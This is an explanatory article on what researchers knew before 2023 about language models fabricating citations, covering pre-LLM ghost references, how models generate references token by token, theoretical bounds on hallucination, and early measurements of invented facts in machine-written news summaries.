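# What was known about language models fabricating references before 2023

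## Background: fabricated references and the dates that matter

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. When a user asks such a program for sources, it can write references to papers, books and court cases that do not exist, with plausible authors, years and page numbers. This flaw became widely known in 2023, after lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had fabricated. How surprising the flaw should have been by then depends on what researchers and developers already knew and whom they had told.

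The program reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In training, engineers run a large collection of text through it, and at each point the program assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text would get a higher probability another time. After many such adjustments, the program gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It can consult a library catalogue only if somebody connects it to one, and ChatGPT had no such connection at its launch.

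A full citation gives readers everything they need to find the source, according to *Google Scholar*, a Tilburg University library guide. A writer who cites a source promises that it exists and that it supports the claim. Topaz and colleagues spell out both promises in a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Readers and peer reviewers mostly take these promises on trust. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers in *GhostCite*. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small and dates from after ChatGPT's release, but there is little reason to think that reviewers were stricter before.

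### Three kinds of error

A fabricated reference points to a work or court case that does not exist. Xu and colleagues found one in a paper from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The reference credits an Alex Brown and a James Wilson with "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", an article supposedly published in 2023 in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. The major databases have no record of it. Librarians often call these ghost references, whether a person or a machine produced them.

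A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets one or more details wrong. For example, a 2021 conference paper cited Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Kenny and Keane wrote a paper on that subject for the conference named, but its title was much longer and rather different. Xu and colleagues needed an extensive manual search to find it.

A citation can also point to a real work, correctly described, that does not support the claim. For example, a brief might cite a genuine decision for a rule that the court rejected. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, calls this "citation unfaithfulness". Checking that the case exists will not expose the error, so somebody has to read the decision.

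The line between fabricated and corrupted references is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the right venue, but with every author wrong and a page number at which no paper starts. The study classes it as hallucinated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, look only for titles that do not exist, so their method would not have flagged it. Under the definitions above, it is a badly corrupted reference.

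A fabrication rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted. Walters and Wilder counted fabricated references separately from real ones with errors in a 2023 study, which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, were fabricated, and that 43% of the rest had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. Counting both together would give a failure rate of about 74%.

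There is also some evidence that the errors arise separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three recent models with web search for the reference entries of 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. In the faulty entries, either the author, title and venue were wrong together, as if the model had substituted another work, or only one field was wrong.

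### The word "hallucination"

Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when neither the source given to the model nor the facts support it. The term covers far more than fabricated references. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where it was first used almost as praise for programs that filled in missing detail to sharpen a blurry image. Later authors used it for mistakes, such as image captions that mention objects that aren't in the picture, and researchers working on generated text adopted that sense.

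The standard definition of hallucination was text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. This suits tasks such as summarising, where the model is given a document. Ji and colleagues give the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source text has 2019. This is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source doesn't mention, the hallucination is extrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination may be true, so faithfulness (staying within what the source supports) is distinct from factuality (being true of the world). Somebody who asks ChatGPT for court cases usually supplies no source document, so the answer can only be tested for factuality.

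The word "hallucination" has remained in use despite objections. In psychology it means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Critics who make this point often prefer "confabulation", the term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. Another objection, which seems more serious, is that "hallucination" suggests a temporary breakdown, whereas a model writes true and false references by the same process of prediction.

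### Ghost references before language models

People produced references to nonexistent works long before software could. The best-documented case is "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, which supposedly appeared in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden, noticed it in the author guidelines of a journal published by Elsevier and tried to look it up. The nearest match for the journal was an Italian one that did not start until 2002. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs.

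In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing (2017) worked out how the Van der Geer reference spread. In October 2017, the citation index Web of Science listed 398 papers that cited it. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and nearly two thirds of those came from Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. Harzing found the reference in a conference's submission template, which laid out an entire article for authors to overwrite, including a reference list with Van der Geer as the sample entry, and some authors apparently left it in.

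That explains stray entries at the start or end of a list, but it does not fully explain the papers that used the phantom as evidence. Harzing could open twelve of the twenty most cited papers, and eight of them cited the phantom to support a specific statement unrelated to scientific writing. She guesses that numbered references hid the mistake from authors and editors, and that a software bug may have contributed. Citations continued after the press coverage. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, found more than 500, and a page at Rutgers University (2020) recorded 1,180 in Google Scholar, Google's academic search engine, which covers more publications than Web of Science.

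Copying does the rest. Two decades before ChatGPT, Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined the misprints in citations of a celebrated 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Among 4,300 citations they counted 196 misprints, but only 45 different ones, and a single wrong page number accounted for 78. People seldom make the same slip independently, so most of the 196 must have come from somebody else's reference list. If D is the number of distinct misprints and T the total, then the share of citing authors who consulted the original, or some other trusted source, is at most roughly

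R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

A fuller model, which allows for new misprints during copying, gives 0.22. The paper puts the chance of repeating somebody's one-digit misprint in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000, which is too low, because there are only 36 ways to get a single digit wrong. But even if all 196 misprints were of that kind, chance would produce each version only five or six times, far fewer than 78. The evidence for copying is therefore solid. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) later estimated that authors copy 70–90% of all citations from other papers' lists. It is harder to establish whether the copiers had also read the work.

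Databases can make such errors look more official. Google Scholar marks some results "citation" and gives no link for them. According to Google Scholar's *Help* in 2008, these are articles that other articles cite but that Google has not found online. Many are real works that exist only on paper, but a misremembered title can get a record in the same way, and its growing citation count then reassures the next person who finds it. Tay traces one nonexistent work with 43 citations, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. He warns, however, that the citing papers are of such poor quality that their dates may be wrong.

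Xu and colleagues report a firmer case. A paper at USENIX Security 2022, a leading computer-security conference held months before ChatGPT came out, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from the proceedings of a 2021 symposium. They checked the complete proceedings, and the cited paper is not in them. Nobody knows how the reference came about.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common ghost references were. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The share they could not match to a real work stayed roughly flat from 2020 until late 2022, then rose sharply in 2023. Before the rise, the unmatched references were largely formatting problems and works that the databases do not index, so they are a poor count of ghost references. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023, according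 to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In computer science, Xu and colleagues found an untraceable or badly garbled reference in 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, about 25 times the biomedical rate. Different fields and different counting rules probably explain most of the gap.

As the flat line shows, invented references from language models had no visible effect on the scientific literature by the end of 2022, so hardly anyone could have learned of the flaw from reading it. The evidence has to come from people who tested or used the models.

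### What "known" means, and when

Saying that a flaw was "known" can leave unclear who knew what. Somebody may have shown the flaw in examples, or measured how often it occurs. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Alkaissi and McFarlane showed examples from ChatGPT in early 2023. They got five references on a medical topic, and all five had nonexistent titles, with database numbers that led to unrelated papers. That result gives no rate for any other topic. To measure the flaw, somebody has to put a fixed set of questions to a model, check the answers by a stated rule and report a percentage, as Walters and Wilder did across 42 topics.

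Telling users about a flaw is separate from measuring it, since researchers can measure it carefully in a paper that no lawyer reads. Users need a warning where they will see it, in words that would lead them to check a citation. A lawyer could read a warning that answers may contain errors without suspecting that an entire court decision might be invented.

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Lawyers filed the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, in federal court in Manhattan on 1 March 2023. Later that month, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4, with a system card, a document that describes a product and its known limits. The judge sanctioned the lawyers on 22 June 2023.

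The end of 2022 is a sensible cut-off because ChatGPT had been public for only a month. After that, it becomes hard to separate what researchers had established from what millions of users were finding for themselves. Anything in print by 31 December had also been available for at least two months when the lawyers filed. A few documents from early 2023 still count because they report earlier work. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, when OpenAI began testing it for the system card. Ji and colleagues posted their survey in February 2022, though the journal did not print it until March 2023. These documents are good evidence of what their authors knew in 2022, but much weaker evidence of what anyone had told the lawyers. The system card is no evidence of what the lawyers had been told, because it came out after the brief.

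## How a language model writes a reference word by word

The way language models produce text gave reason to expect fabricated references long before anyone measured them. In an example from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The prompt fixed the order of the fields: author, year, title, journal, volume, issue, pages. The model returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", in volume 12, issue 1 of the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, pages 1–10. No such article exists, but the journal is real, the opening of the title comes from a real paper, and Chitturi and Raghunathan are the names of real authors.

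Nobody recorded the probabilities behind that answer, but the model built it as usual, one token at a time. Because the prompt asks for an author first, surnames from marketing research probably rank high. The model picks the beginning of "Chitturi", and its next prediction depends on both the prompt and that beginning. After the last author, an opening parenthesis is almost certain because the format has one there. The year is much less certain, and the probability is spread over many candidates. Next, the model adds words that are common in titles about customer data, then a journal that publishes such titles, then a volume number that suits the journal and the year. Even the page range fits, because the first issue of a volume usually starts on page 1.

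Each word is a reasonable choice given the text before it. But the program never goes back to change a name, and it cannot check that the paper exists because it has no catalogue to consult.

Changing how the program picks a token does not guarantee a correct reference. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely token. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a blog post about networks that write one character at a time, reports that a high temperature gives more varied text with more mistakes. At a temperature near zero, a network trained on Paul Graham's essays repeated one phrase about startups endlessly. A low temperature keeps the program from picking an unlikely year, but the most likely year may also be wrong.

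### The formula and the training loss

Write c for the prompt and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the tokens of the reference. The probability that the model produces the whole reference is a product with one factor for each step:

P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The last factor might be the probability of the final digit of the page range, given the prompt and the rest of the reference.

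In training, engineers adjust the model so that the same kind of product becomes large for text that people actually wrote. They work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and minimise a quantity called the loss, averaged over the training text:

Loss = −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, a token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

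Neither formula contains a term for whether the work exists. The loss only compares the model's predictions with the training text. If that text includes many copies of a phantom reference, such as the one to Van der Geer, reproducing it lowers the loss just as reproducing a real reference does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false.

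Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that writing one word at a time is not a statistical cause of fabrication. Some researchers have blamed it because a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending. But any set of probabilities for whole references can be expressed as word-by-word probabilities, so a model whose probabilities exactly matched error-free text could write in order and never invent anything. Kalai and Vempala allow that real networks, which have limited computation, may still begin sentences they cannot finish truthfully. When a wrong probability leads to an error, the error stays in the text and affects all the later choices.

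### Seven fields, each 90% reliable

Suppose that a reference has seven fields: title, first author, co-authors, year, journal, volume and pages. Suppose also that a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, and that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field says nothing about the others. The probability that the whole reference is right is then

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

More than half of the references would contain an error, although each field taken alone looks fairly reliable.

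In reality the errors are not independent, partly because some references are much easier than others. A model may have met a famous paper thousands of times in training and an obscure one hardly at all. Say that four references in five are easy, with each field right 99% of the time, and that the figure for the rest is 54%. The average is still 90%, but the share of entirely correct references is now

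0.8 × 0.99⁷ + 0.2 × 0.54⁷ ≈ 0.75.

The order of writing adds to the effect. A correct title makes the correct journal easier to predict, whereas an invented title has no correct journal. Errors therefore cluster, so for the same average accuracy, more references come out perfect than the 48% expected if errors were independent. More also come out wrong in every field. With independent errors, all seven fields would be wrong once in ten million references, but in the mixture this happens about once in 1,150. The share of perfect references would fall below 48% only if an error in one field tended to make errors in the others less likely, and there is little sign of that.

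In Niimi's main experiment, GPT-4.1 supplied 100 references across 20 areas of computer science without a search tool, and Niimi checked them by hand. Only 15 were fully correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper, even though the prompt told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Among the 68, the number of correct fields rose with the paper's citation count (a rank correlation of 0.67). The model tended to get titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals, which seldom appear outside reference lists.

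The wrong details also fit one another, which makes a false reference harder to spot. One answer was a garbled version of a 2020 article by Goodfellow and others in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The model gave the year as 2023 instead of 2020 and the volume as 66 instead of 63. The magazine publishes one volume a year, and volume 66 is the correct one for 2023.

The year was an exception because its accuracy had no relation to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler possibility is that the model copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and contained a template with 2023 in the year field. All four faulty references that Niimi prints beside the real ones are dated 2023.

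### Why the format comes before the facts

Every reference in the training text shows the format, but only copies of one particular reference contain its page numbers. Training therefore reinforces the parenthesis after the authors' names, or the dash between page numbers, far more often than any single paper's details. OpenAI similarly explains that errors in spelling and matching parentheses disappear as models grow because both follow consistent patterns. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a program could not work it out from any number of pet photographs.

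Karpathy saw this order of learning when he trained a network on *War and Peace* and sampled its output every 100 rounds. After 100 rounds, it produced jumbled letters with spaces between groups that looked like words. By 300, it had begun to use quotation marks and full stops, and by 500 it could spell short words such as "we" and "his". By about 2,000, it spelled most longer words and names correctly. Themes spanning several words emerged much later.

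Another of his networks was trained on the source code of the Linux operating system. When it started a new file, it sometimes reproduced the GNU licence, a standard legal notice, character by character, and then made up the code underneath. The notice is repeated across many files, while the code below it differs. A third network was trained on a list of 8,000 baby names, and about 90% of the names it produced were not on the list. New names are the desired result there, but a network that generates paper titles in the same way produces fabricated references.

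### An invented web address in 2015

Karpathy also trained a network on 96 megabytes of raw Wikipedia text, including the codes that editors use for links and headings. The network generated nonsense articles in which the codes were mostly correct. One article contained a link to a page at yahoo.com. Karpathy was already using "hallucinated" in its present sense, seven years before ChatGPT, when he told readers that the address "doesn't actually exist, the model just hallucinated it".

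Another sample included Wikipedia's template for citing a journal, with "Cerling Nonforest Department" as the identifier and "Newlymeslated" as the format. Karpathy printed it to show the structure the network had learned and did not comment on its content, though he did point out that the network had made up the time and identification numbers in a third sample. False sources were therefore public in 2015, but Karpathy presented them as a curiosity, and they could hardly have misled anyone because the text around them was gibberish.

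Four years later, the surrounding text had become readable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published samples that its staff had chosen by hand and described failures including repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries, depending on how well the training text covered the subject. For well-covered subjects, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the attempts were reasonable, but the model could perform poorly on highly technical or esoteric content.

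"Reasonable" here seems to mean coherent rather than true, so the 50% does not measure accuracy. Still, OpenAI had said publicly that quality fell on subjects that were rare in the training text, and most scholarly papers and court decisions are rare there.

### The later theory: facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala offered a mathematical explanation in November 2023, five months after the judge sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*. They proved that even a well-trained model must make a certain share of false statements if it meets specific conditions. Several of their assumptions make it easier for the model to be accurate: the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, and there is no misleading prompt.

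The facts are arbitrary, meaning nobody can infer them from other facts. An example is what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. False statements of this sort vastly outnumber true ones, and all those absent from the training text are equally likely to be true. Finally, the model is calibrated. Roughly, if it generates each statement in a group with a given probability, those statements appear in real text with that same probability on average.

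The proof relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that the training text mentions facts 1,000 times in all, and that 200 of the mentions are of facts that appear nowhere else. Remove one mention at random. The chance that the remaining text lacks that fact is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. By the same reasoning, the next fact to come from the same source will be new with a probability of about 20%. A calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen. Since it cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. In symbols,

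H ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

H is the share of false statements in the model's output, M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, C measures how badly calibrated the model is, and n is the number of training documents. There are at most e⁻ˢ true statements for every false one. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million documents and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.006. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one, the term before it is 0.82 at the same δ, which makes the bound useless.

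The proof also assumes that unseen facts are, on average, equally common in real text. Without that assumption, the third term grows in proportion to n, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound becomes vacuous once the training collection is large enough.

The relationship appears in practice, at least in small models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models on film records with six fields: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. The models wrote new records field by field, choosing each field based on the one before it, much as a larger model writes a reference. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records did not reach 100% because calibration worsened at the same time, which the bound allows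 for. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made some models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training data, which cut false output by up to 40%.

The theory fits fabricated references poorly, however, as Kalai and Vempala point out. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a paper usually appears on a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Few references appear only once, so M is low and the bound does not predict invented titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as the cause instead, since a network has to store references along with everything else it learns in a fixed set of numbers. In the latest version of the theory, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) keep this view and observe that a network is less reliable than a database of titles.

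Niimi's results support them. GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost perfectly only for papers with more than roughly 1,200 citations, though many of the less-cited papers had very probably appeared more than once in its training data. But the argument from publicity is weaker for court decisions, many of which nobody cites again. A user may also ask for something that does not exist. Kalai and Vempala note that a prompt beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" may have no true continuation. A request for decisions supporting a rule that no court has adopted may have none either.

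### A model can decline to answer

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never says anything false, so hallucination cannot be inevitable for all models. Kalai and Vempala's first version left out such answers, although they warned against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) added prompts and refusals in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and declines everything else. The program is not calibrated, because it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text.

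Their proof turns the model into a judge of validity. Mix valid texts and errors half and half, and call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − miscalibration.

If a model's probabilities cannot separate true statements from false ones, the model will generate false ones. For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a collection in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, and conclude that a model with only next-word training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts small terms that come to about two percentage points with 100 million training examples, so the guaranteed minimum is closer to 18%, and lower still if the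 model is miscalibrated.

A model at this stage can in principle decline, but its training data contains few examples of this. Kalai and Vempala remark that people seldom stop in print to admit that they don't know, and this must be especially true in reference lists.

Developers can train a model further so that it declines more often, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A newer model declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, yet o4-mini ranks higher if only correct answers count. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the test. If a wrong answer loses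 nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

### What researchers understood before 2023

The procedure was already standard. The introduction to *Character-level Recurrent Neural Networks in Practice* (2018) describes it as a way of generating "new and unseen text" and credits Alex Graves with generating text in the form of a Wikipedia article in 2013. The main ideas behind the later theory are older. Good's estimate dates from 1953, and the definition of calibration comes from a 1982 paper on weather forecasts.

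Researchers had proposed other causes by 2022. Kalai and Vempala cite work from that year on models that repeat falsehoods in their training text. They also cite a study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that models carry some information about which of their own answers are wrong. The proof that connects false statements to facts seen only once came later, as did the full argument about test scores, but neither was needed to foresee fabricated references. Anyone who understood the product formula in 2018 could have concluded that a language model would sometimes cite works that do not exist, though finding out how often required experiments.

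## Invented facts measured in machine-written summaries

Summaries gave researchers their first good chance to count invented facts. Someone checking a summary only needs to see whether the source document supports each statement, while checking a free-standing text means finding out whether each statement is true, which can take hours. News sites also supplied plenty of material, since they publish huge numbers of articles with short summaries.

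Abstractive summarising systems can invent facts because they write new sentences word by word, with the document as part of the prompt. They were trained to imitate human-written summaries, whether or not the document supported those summaries. Extractive systems copy sentences from the document, so they may leave out something important but add nothing.

### The first counts, 2017 to 2019

Cao, Wei and colleagues believed their 2017 paper, *Faithful to the Original*, was the first to study the problem. They worked with systems that shorten the opening sentence of a news story to a headline of about eight words. One story reported a delay in returning Bosnian Muslim refugees to their homes after the UN's refugee agency, the UNHCR, pulled out of a joint scheme. A standard system wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia". Both halves are wrong, because it was the refugees'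 return that was postponed, and the agency had left a scheme rather than the country. The system tended to treat words near a verb as that verb's subject or object.

Cao and colleagues read machine-written headlines for 100 randomly chosen sentences and classed 68 as faithful, 27 as fake and 5 as too incomplete to judge. They then built a system that also took a list of short factual statements, which another program had extracted from the sentence. On the same 100 sentences, it produced 6 fake headlines. The margin of error on the 27 is about nine percentage points either way, but the drop to 6 is too large to be chance.

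Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, also found factual inconsistencies in summaries of whole articles. They read 200 summaries by abstractive systems and found inconsistencies in 60 of them (30%). One summary described Brady Olson, a high-school teacher in Washington State, as the person who opened fire, when according to the article he had tackled the student who did.

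In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers check every sentence of a summary against its article. Nine workers judged each summary because, in a trial, adding more did not improve their agreement with the researchers' own annotators. A summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences contradicted the article or added something to it. On 100 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, summaries from the two newest systems were incorrect 25% and 26% of the time, compared with 8% for an older system that copied more from the articles. One summary included the sentence "prince george is due to give birth to her second child", but in the article the duchess was giving birth and George was becoming an older brother.

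Three groups had put the error rate of leading systems between 25% and 30%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Cao and colleagues judged eight-word headlines, while Falke and colleagues checked summaries of more than 50 words. The same rate per summary means far fewer errors per word in the longer summaries.

### The count on 500 BBC articles

The most thorough of the early studies came from Google. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. They drew 500 articles at random from the part of the collection that researchers hold back for testing, and took a summary of each from four systems:

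- PtGen can copy words from the article as well as write its own.
- TConvS2S also receives information about the article's topics.
- TranS2S starts its training from random numbers.
- BertS2S has much the same design as TranS2S but starts from BERT, a Google model that had already trained on a large body of general text.

Including the journalists' own sentences, there were 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Maynez and colleagues trained three annotators in two pilot rounds, and all three then judged every pair. They marked any words that the article did not support and labelled them intrinsic if they misrepresented something in the article, or extrinsic if they had no basis in it. Paraphrases and sound inferences did not count. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words, so a single wrong first name could be enough. The annotators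 agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to decide whether the hallucinated machine summaries were nevertheless true. The table gives the results as percentages of the 500 summaries. A summary can contain both types of error.

| Result | PtGen | TConvS2S | TranS2S | BertS2S | Journalists |
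|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 19.9 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 7.4 |
| Extrinsic | 63.3 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Either | 75.3 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Faithful | 24.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| Faithful or true | 27.3 | 26.9 | 25.3 | 34.7 | not checked |

Between 73.1% and 79.3% of the machine summaries contained a hallucination, usually an extrinsic one. BertS2S did best, but only 34.7% of its summaries were either faithful to the article or true. Its lead over TranS2S suggests that earlier training on general text helps a system add correct facts.

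Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. In their detailed figures, the share is about 94% for the four systems together and just under 90% for BertS2S. The test was strict, because the annotators judged each summary as a whole, and it counted as true only if all three agreed that it was. One false detail could therefore make a summary count as erroneous even if its other additions were correct.

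In the study's best-known example, an article reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of Parliament, had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A fifth system, which started from OpenAI's GPT-2, wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 election. No Conservative MP has that name. The article doesn't give the year either, but 2016 is correct, so the sentence contains a false extrinsic hallucination (the name) and a true one (the year). The summary also places the candidate in Labour's contest, although the article makes clear which candidate belongs to which party. PtGen called Goldsmith "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", presumably because the article mentions UKIP and the party's leader at the time was Nigel Farage.

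The table does not include the system that invented Goldwin. Maynez and colleagues left it out of the human evaluation because it scored poorly on the standard automatic measures. This is unfortunate, because it was the system most closely related to the model behind ChatGPT, and the study showed that those measures are a poor guide to faithfulness.

### Why the journalists also scored 76.9%

The main objection to the study is that, by the same rule, 76.9% of the journalists' sentences were hallucinated (last column of the table), a higher share than for PtGen or BertS2S. The share is so high because each XSum "summary" is really the sentence that introduces the article on the BBC's site. A journalist who gives somebody's full name and office there need not repeat them further down, so once the sentence is separated from the article, the article no longer supports those details. A system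 trained on about 204,000 such pairs will learn to add details that the article lacks.

Other results confirm that the dataset matters a great deal. Falke and colleagues tested an older system with the same design as PtGen on news summaries that stay closer to their articles, and found it incorrect in only 8% of cases. The two studies used different rules, but Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, applied one rule to systems on both datasets. They removed sentences copied straight from the article and had annotators judge 200 of the rest for each system and dataset. With the PtGen design, an average of 70% of annotators called a sentence faithful on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, against 40% on XSum. With a system based on BERT, the averages were 95% and 61%.

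But background knowledge can only explain why a system adds facts, not why it distorts what the article does contain. These distortions, called intrinsic errors, appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' sentences and 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems' sentences, and the difference is statistically significant for all four systems. Some of the journalists' errors are also harmless. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has gone beyond the text but has not misled anyone.

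The facts that journalists added were probably more accurate than those that machines added, even though the extrinsic figures are similar. The journalists knew the facts they added, whereas a system that has learned to supply a first name has to guess one if the article doesn't give it. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' sentences were true, which is reasonable for the BBC, but they did not check them, so nobody measured the human error rate on this point. The 73.1% to 79.3% is therefore best read as the rate for systems trained to add detail, and the intrinsic errors as better evidence of a weakness in the systems themselves.

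### Why the standard score missed the errors

Researchers had compared summarising systems for years without noticing how often the summaries were false. They relied on ROUGE, a family of scores dating from 2004 that compare a machine summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two share, ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words they share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.

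The Bosnian headline shows what can go wrong. The human version was "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed". It has five words, and four of them also occur in the machine's nine-word headline. Precision, the share of the machine's words that match, is 4/9. Recall, the share of the human's words that the machine found, is 4/5. ROUGE-1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × 4 / (9 + 5) ≈ 0.57.

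A headline with both halves wrong scored far above the system's average of 0.34. The Goldwin summary scored 0.42, also above the average of the best system in its study. The calculation does not use the source document or account for who did what to whom.

Kryściński and colleagues had five judges rate summaries by 13 systems on 100 articles. The correlation between ROUGE and the ratings for factual consistency was between 0.03 and 0.08, close to zero. Comparing each summary with up to ten human-written ones, instead of one, did not help. They also noted that researchers who added human ratings usually asked about relevance and fluency rather than factual consistency. In the study by Falke and colleagues, the system with the highest ROUGE scores made errors in three times as many summaries as the one with the lowest.

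Maynez and colleagues found slightly higher correlations with faithfulness, from 0.16 to 0.20. An entailment test did much better, at 0.43. One text entails another if the second follows from the first. The researchers trained a BERT model on pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailing, contradicting or neutral, then used it to estimate the probability that an article entails its summary. This test doesn't require a human-written summary. Its correlation with truth was weaker, at 0.26, as one would expect, since it compares the summary only with the article.

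They also used the test to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for BertS2S alone to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9 on its 100-point scale. The gain is modest, and a system can always pass the test by copying the first sentence of an article.

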